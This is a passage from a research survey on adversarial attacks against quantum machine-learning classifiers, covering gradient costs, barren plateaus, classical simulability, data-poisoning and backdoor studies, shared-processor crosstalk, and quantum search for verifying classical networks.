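| Thermal or localised | 10 superconducting | 30 angles open to attack | Gradients measured on the processor |
| Q or T | 20 superconducting | 169 | Gradients measured on the processor |
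| Excited or not | 20 superconducting | 20 angles, 8 of them attacked | Gradients measured on the processor |
| Digit 0 or 1 | 1 trapped ion | 784 | Genetic search |
| Four bar symbols | 4 trapped ions | 16 | Gradients from a classical simulation |

An ordinary computer can simulate every one of these classifiers, even those with 20 qubits, so none of the experiments tests an attacker who must rely on a quantum processor because the circuit is too large to simulate. All but one of the tasks have only two classes, and those classes are easy to tell apart. Nakhl and colleagues' five-qubit test on an IBM processor, which uses two simple shapes, has the same limitations.

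The tests were also small. The 20-qubit bounds come from ten inputs per task, the single-ion accuracies from 100 images and the robustness scores from 200 inputs. The researchers limited their perturbations differently, by the number of steps, the angle of a rotation or the resemblance to the original image, so their results cannot be ranked against one another or against those of classical networks tested with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Guan and Ying call for standard benchmarks across types of hardware, including neutral atoms and photonic processors.

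## What quantum hardware changes for attackers and defenders

An attacker who cannot simulate a quantum classifier on an ordinary computer has to measure its gradients on a quantum device, which is slow.

### The cost of a gradient

The parameter-shift rule requires two circuits for every input angle, so an input with 256 angles needs 512 circuits per gradient. If each circuit takes 10,000 shots and the processor runs 10,000 shots per second, one gradient takes about 8.5 minutes, and a ten-step PGD attack on one image takes nearly an hour and a half. If the circuit loads each angle three times, every loading needs its own pair of circuits, and the attack takes over four hours. In a simulation, automatic differentiation computes the whole gradient in a small multiple of the time needed to run the circuit once.

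Shot noise also limits which slopes the attacker can use. With 10,000 shots per circuit, the standard error of a slope is about 0.007. FGSM uses only the sign of each slope, but at this precision the measured sign of a 0.001 slope is close to random. Reducing the standard error to 0.0005 would take 200 times as many shots, or 28 hours per gradient.

An attacker can save time by changing only the most sensitive pixels, as in the 20-qubit benchmark. The attacker can also shift all the numbers at once in a random direction, which takes two circuits but gives the slope only in that direction.

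Adversarial training takes much more processor time than an attack, because an attacker may need only one altered image while the defender needs thousands. Lu, Duan and Deng's simulated adversarial training used 20,000 images and three attack steps per image. With 256 angles per image, the processor in this example would need almost a year to compute the attacks for one pass through the images.

### Barren plateaus

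In many circuits, the slopes shrink exponentially as the number of qubits grows, a problem known as a barren plateau. *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues, 2023) defines it using the variance of the loss over random choices of the circuit's angles. On a barren plateau, this variance falls exponentially with the number of qubits n, so almost every choice of angles gives nearly the same loss. A circuit has no barren plateau if the variance falls no faster than 1 divided by some power of n.

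Slopes are small because the space is so large. A classifier's output is y = Tr(Mρ). For n qubits, each of the two matrices can be written as a list of 4ⁿ weights, one per Pauli string, and y is the sum of the products of matching weights. If the lists are long and unrelated, this sum is close to zero. For a 40-qubit circuit that behaves like a random one, a typical slope is about one in a million. Measuring a single output that precisely takes about 10¹² shots, or three and a half years at 10,000 shots per second.

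Training a quantum classifier needs gradients with respect to the circuit's adjustable angles, while an attack needs gradients with respect to the input. When the data are encoded as rotation angles, the concentration that causes barren plateaus can make both gradients very small. But barren plateaus describe circuits with randomly chosen angles, and an attacker targets a trained circuit, where the input gradients may not be small.

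A usable classifier's output cannot be flat everywhere. Suppose a classifier takes 256 input angles between 0 and π/2 and outputs 0.5 for one image and −0.5 for another. These inputs are at most about 25 apart in Euclidean distance, so the average slope along the straight line between them is at least about 0.04, regardless of the number of qubits. The output may still be flat around a particular image, but an attacker can then start from an image of the other class and work back towards it. A barren plateau therefore mainly protects classifiers whose training failed. If it hides the gradient of a working classifier, it is a form of gradient masking and does not remove any adversarial examples.

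*Mind the gaps* (2025) points out that, in addition to barren plateaus, the loss tends to have many local minima that are hard to escape, which also makes training difficult. But a model with a barren plateau can still be trainable if the training method doesn't follow local slopes, as Gil-Fuster, Gyurik and colleagues (2024) show in *On the relation between trainability and dequantization of variational quantum learning models*.

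### Trainable circuits and classical copies

Designers avoid barren plateaus by giving the circuit some structure, such as a symmetry or a small number of layers. Cerezo and colleagues argue that the same structure usually lets a classical computer calculate the output.

When a classifier runs a 100-qubit circuit with five layers of gates between neighbouring qubits and measures one qubit, only gates with a path to that qubit can affect the result. Those gates act on at most ten qubits, so someone who wants to copy the classifier can discard all the other gates and simulate ten qubits, which takes 1,024 amplitudes instead of about 10³⁰. Measuring a quantity that involves all 100 qubits prevents this shortcut but brings back the barren plateau.

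The general recipe has three steps. One finds the small set of Pauli strings that matter, works out how the circuit acts on them, and determines their weights in the input state. The proof that a circuit has no barren plateau usually identifies the set. Cerezo and colleagues examined eleven families of circuits and found a way to simulate each, including these five:

| Circuit | What keeps the calculation small | Angle settings covered |
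|---|---|---|
| Few layers, gates between neighbours | The measured qubit depends on few others | All |
| Symmetric under swapping qubits | Many Pauli strings share the same weight | All |
| Quantum convolutional network | Strings on many qubits contribute little | Most |
| Angles that start near zero | Few strings have large weights near the start | Most near the start |
| Noise biased towards one state | Only a small group of qubits still matters | Most |

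"Most" here means most randomly chosen angles, and training might lead to one of the exceptions. But in standard tests of quantum convolutional networks, the trained angles stayed in the region that a classical computer can simulate.

The last step of the recipe may require a quantum computer. If the input is an unknown quantum state, someone has to prepare many copies, measure them and store the results. The rest of the calculation is classical. An attacker working with classical data can often skip the preparation and measurement. With one pixel per qubit, a short formula gives the weights, and with amplitude encoding the attacker already knows every amplitude.

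An attacker who knows the angles of a trainable classifier may be able to copy it to an ordinary computer and compute as many gradients as the attack needs, without shot noise. The defender can use the same copy for adversarial training. But if a classical copy works as well as the original, there is little reason to run the quantum version.

### Exceptions to the argument

Cerezo and colleagues acknowledge that not every trainable circuit has a classical copy. They construct a counterexample from a cryptographic problem, though they call it highly contrived. Their argument also does not cover circuits that train well in practice without a proof that they will, or training that starts from a well-chosen point in an otherwise flat landscape.

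Gil-Fuster and colleagues prove that no classical model can match some layered, gradient-trained quantum models. They build on an earlier quantum kernel that solves a classification task based on discrete logarithms. Classical computers cannot solve this task efficiently under standard cryptographic assumptions. Whether any such quantum model is useful in practice remains open.

Simulating a quantum circuit is different from matching its performance. A classical model may classify as well as a quantum one even when no classical computer can calculate the quantum model's output. An attacker who can simulate the circuit can compute its exact gradients. A classical model that only performs as well can serve as a substitute for a transfer attack, which may fail.

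Later work has narrowed the disagreement but not settled it. *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (2026) gives a condition that rules out barren plateaus and does not by itself make a circuit easy to simulate. But all of its plateau-free examples can run on a classical computer. In one of them, the state of n qubits stays within a space of n + 1 dimensions, so describing 50 qubits takes 51 numbers instead of about 10¹⁵. *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026), a review, still lists the trade-off as a central open question.

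A classical copy can also be possible but require a lot of computation. *Stacking the Deck* (Khatri, Zohren and Matos, 2026) proposes a circuit of l layers, each combining k simpler circuits, that lets the designer choose how hard it is to simulate classically. The best known classical method takes about k²ˡn³ steps, while the quantum circuit needs about lkn² gates. The variance of the loss is at least of order 1/(nk³ˡ).

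With 50 qubits, ten layers and k = 2, that means about 10¹¹ classical steps and 50,000 quantum gates, ignoring constant factors. A modern graphics processor can perform 10¹¹ steps in under a second. If the variance were as small as the bound allows, measuring the variations in the loss would take about 5 × 10¹⁰ shots, which would last about two months at 10,000 shots per second. The real variance may be much larger, but the gate count alone does not show that the quantum device is faster.

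### Quantum data in transit

The recipient of a classical file can check it against a stored copy or a checksum. An unknown quantum state does not allow this, because no physical process can copy it and measuring it generally disturbs it. A recipient who measures the state to check it may no longer be able to classify it.

If the sender knows the states and can prepare many of them, the two parties can use up some as tests. Suppose an attacker shifts every state by a trace distance of 0.1, enough to flip a label with a margin of 0.2. For pure states, this lowers the fidelity to 0.99. A measurement that the correct state always passes then detects the tampering once in a hundred tests on average, so 300 tests detect it with 95% probability. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on the number of qubits, unlike Liu and Wittek's estimate of order d⁴ copies for random states.

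Noise makes the test harder. If 1% of untouched states already fail, the recipient has to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of about 2%, which takes roughly 1,500 tests. The test also works only if the attacker can't tell test states from data. The secret random encodings that Gong, Yuan and colleagues proposed would help hide the difference.

This is mostly a problem for the future. *Entangled Frontiers* (He, 2026), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes a pipeline in which quantum sensors send quantum data to a quantum computer without converting it to classical form. It treats this pipeline as a long-term vision that depends on technology that doesn't yet exist.

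Catak and colleagues identify the measurement as another point of attack, with no direct classical equivalent. In the one-qubit classifier, an attacker who slightly rotated the measurement axis would move the decision boundary for every input. The physical mechanism is new, but the effect is the same as tampering with the last layer of a classical network. This attack also requires access to the machine.

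### Shared processors

Most people who use a quantum computer reach it through a cloud service from a company such as IBM, Amazon or Microsoft. If the provider runs several customers' circuits on one chip at once, the customers' qubits can disturb one another. According to Nowmi and colleagues, one customer may be able to use disturbances in their own qubits to infer what another is running, or may introduce errors into the other's results.

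Classical cloud servers also leak information between customers, for example through timing. But a small electrical disturbance usually leaves a classical bit unchanged, whereas a qubit's state can shift by any amount, so even a slight unwanted rotation affects the result. Brügmann and colleagues relied on this in their ion-trap attack.

A provider can prevent this kind of interference by giving each customer the whole chip, though this lowers capacity. Leaving unused qubits between customers would reduce the interference. Customers can mix in inputs whose correct outputs they know and watch for changes, but they cannot inspect the state halfway through a circuit to find where an error arose.

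The compiler, which translates a circuit into the gates that the device supports, is another weak point. Nowmi and colleagues cite work that recovered a model's structure and approximate trained angles from the translated circuit. Anyone who obtains the translated circuit could compute white-box attacks, on an ordinary computer if the circuit is simple enough. Insiders with access to the compiler could also alter the circuit directly.

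### Poisoned training labels

An attacker can also corrupt the training data without access to the processor. In *Superior resilience to poisoning and amenability to unlearning in quantum machine learning*, Chen and Zhang (2025) report that quantum models withstand wrong labels far better than classical ones.

The researchers compared simulated amplitude-encoded quantum circuits with classical networks on two tasks: telling handwritten 1s from 9s, with 500 training images and 1,000 separate test images, and distinguishing two phases of a chain of 12 quantum magnets by its ground state. In each task, they reversed the labels of a growing share of the training examples and measured accuracy on clean data, averaging over five runs.

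The classical networks memorised the wrong labels, and their accuracy on clean data fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew. The quantum models fitted few of the wrong labels and stayed accurate until about half the labels were wrong, when their accuracy collapsed. Chen and Zhang compare this to a phase transition and consider the resilience an intrinsic feature of quantum models.

With two classes, a collapse when half the labels are wrong can be explained without quantum effects. At that point the labels carry no information. Beyond it, most labels are wrong, so any model that follows the majority will switch to the wrong answer.

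The models also differed greatly in size. By their published dimensions, the circuit for the magnets had fewer than 190 adjustable angles, while the classical network had about 525,000 weights for 197 training states. The network could easily memorise every label, while the circuit had far less capacity to do so. Chen and Zhang saw the same steady decline with smaller networks on this task, but even the smallest had about 65,000 weights. A classical model with as few adjustable numbers as the circuit would be the natural control.

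Their proposed mechanism has a similar weakness. They found that wrong labels increased the curvature of the loss around the trained model about a hundredfold for the classical network but hardly at all for the circuit. A network that is almost certain of every clean label has a curvature close to zero, so even a moderate increase produces a large ratio.

Chen and Zhang also tried to remove the effect of wrong labels, which made up 30% of the total, without retraining the models from scratch. Quick methods worked well on the quantum models, often better than 50 steps of retraining, partly because these models retrained slowly. Retraining worked best for the classical networks.

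### Random and chosen labels

Nowmi and colleagues provide a partial check with ten digit classes. They gave half the training images random wrong labels, and in a separate test they used an attack called QUID, which compares each encoded image with the average state of every class and assigns the label of the most distant class. QUID needs the encoding circuit but not the trained model. The table shows the share of clean accuracy that each model kept.

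| Model | Random labels, 50% wrong | QUID, 10% | QUID, 30% | QUID, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle, 2 layers | 93% | 69% | 23% | 22% |
| Angle, 10 layers | 79% | 80% | 20% | 19% |
| Amplitude, 2 layers | 103% | 56% | 29% | 26% |
| Amplitude, 50 layers | 97% | 74% | 23% | 18% |
| Classical network | 50% | – | – | – |

Nowmi and colleagues say the quantum models resist random labels partly because their clean accuracy is low and partly because their inputs are compressed. Neither reason fits the 50-layer amplitude model well. Its accuracy on clean images was 92.6% before the attack and about 90% after it, compared with 48% for the classical network after the attack, and its 512 compressed numbers keep nearly all the detail in a digit. Its limited capacity is a more likely explanation. If the wrong labels are spread over nine other classes, the correct label is still by far the most common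 for each digit, and a nine-qubit circuit has too few angles to memorise tens of thousands of wrong labels.

The resilience disappeared when the attacker chose the labels. With 30% of the labels wrong, QUID reduced every model in the table to less than a third of its clean accuracy. Nowmi and colleagues call the attack uniquely quantum, but they did not test the same idea on a classical network. An attacker could apply it there, because with amplitude encoding the distances between states follow directly from the image vectors.

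They also tried a backdoor attack, in which the attacker adds a faint pattern to some training images so that the trained model assigns a chosen label to any input with that pattern. With 30% of the images in the chosen class altered, the attack succeeded on 97% to 100% of inputs for amplitude-encoded models without noise. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly fell, so ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor.

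### Quantum computers as tools against classical models

A quantum computer might also help someone attack or verify a classical network. The clearest proven speed-up comes from Grover's algorithm, which finds one item among N possibilities in about 0.8√N evaluations, whereas a classical search needs on the order of N. No quantum algorithm can do substantially better unless the problem has structure to exploit.

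Grover's algorithm is little use for finding adversarial images. If an attacker can raise or lower each of 784 pixels by a fixed amount, there are about 10²³⁶ combinations, and the algorithm would still need about 10¹¹⁸ evaluations. PGD often succeeds in ten steps because it follows the gradient.

Verification looks like a more promising use of quantum search, since a verifier has to rule out every harmful input, but classical hardware can still be much faster. A malware detector that reads 40 yes-or-no features has about 10¹² possible inputs. Grover's algorithm needs about 820,000 evaluations to search them, each of which runs the whole network on error-corrected qubits. If the network performs 10,000 multiplications, each multiplication takes 1,000 quantum gates, and the machine runs a million gates per second, the search takes about three months. A classical processor that performs 10¹⁴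 multiplications per second can check every input in under two minutes. It also gives a proof, while a quantum search that finds nothing gives only high confidence.

The quantum search would use about 8 × 10¹² gates, so the error rate per gate would have to be below about one in ten trillion. Wenting He puts the error rate of two-qubit gates on the best superconducting processors at 0.1% to 1%. Randomised smoothing with quantum amplitude estimation would also need error correction at any useful scale.

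Other ideas have no proven advantage. One proposal is to use a quantum optimiser for the combinatorial part of network verification. Exact verification is NP-complete, and most researchers do not expect quantum computers to solve such problems efficiently in general. *Mind the gaps* reports that decoded quantum interferometry, a recent optimisation algorithm, offers no quantum advantage on unstructured combinatorial problems, though it may on structured ones. Loading a large classical dataset into a quantum device can also cancel the time saved by processing it there.

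Wenting He writes that quantum machine learning could also help attackers produce stronger attacks with less knowledge of the target, or help defenders detect intrusions. The report concludes that it is too early to say which side would benefit more.

### Exposure in 2026

Few people have a reason to attack a quantum classifier today. According to Wenting He, no quantum model has outperformed the best classical AI in a real-world demonstration, and military uses remain largely speculative. The security applications the report describes for quantum classifiers, such as detecting malware or intrusions into drone swarms, are still at the research stage.

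SIPRI's *Emerging risks at the interface of artificial intelligence and quantum computing* (2026) finds that governments mostly treat AI and quantum computing separately. AI has binding laws and national safety institutes, while quantum computing usually falls under broader quantum strategies and export controls. The policy debate on quantum computing centres on two risks, neither of which concerns attacks on quantum classifiers: that a future machine will break today's encryption, and that states will lose their technological lead. The European Commission's draft Quantum Act of November 2026 includes research on using AI to calibrate quantum computers and correct their errors, and SIPRI notes that it also mentions the threat that advanced AI poses to new encryption methods.

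Any quantum classifier deployed in the next few years will probably be a hybrid, in which classical computers store the data, prepare the inputs and manage the model. An attacker could target those classical parts with ordinary methods, without attacking the quantum processor.
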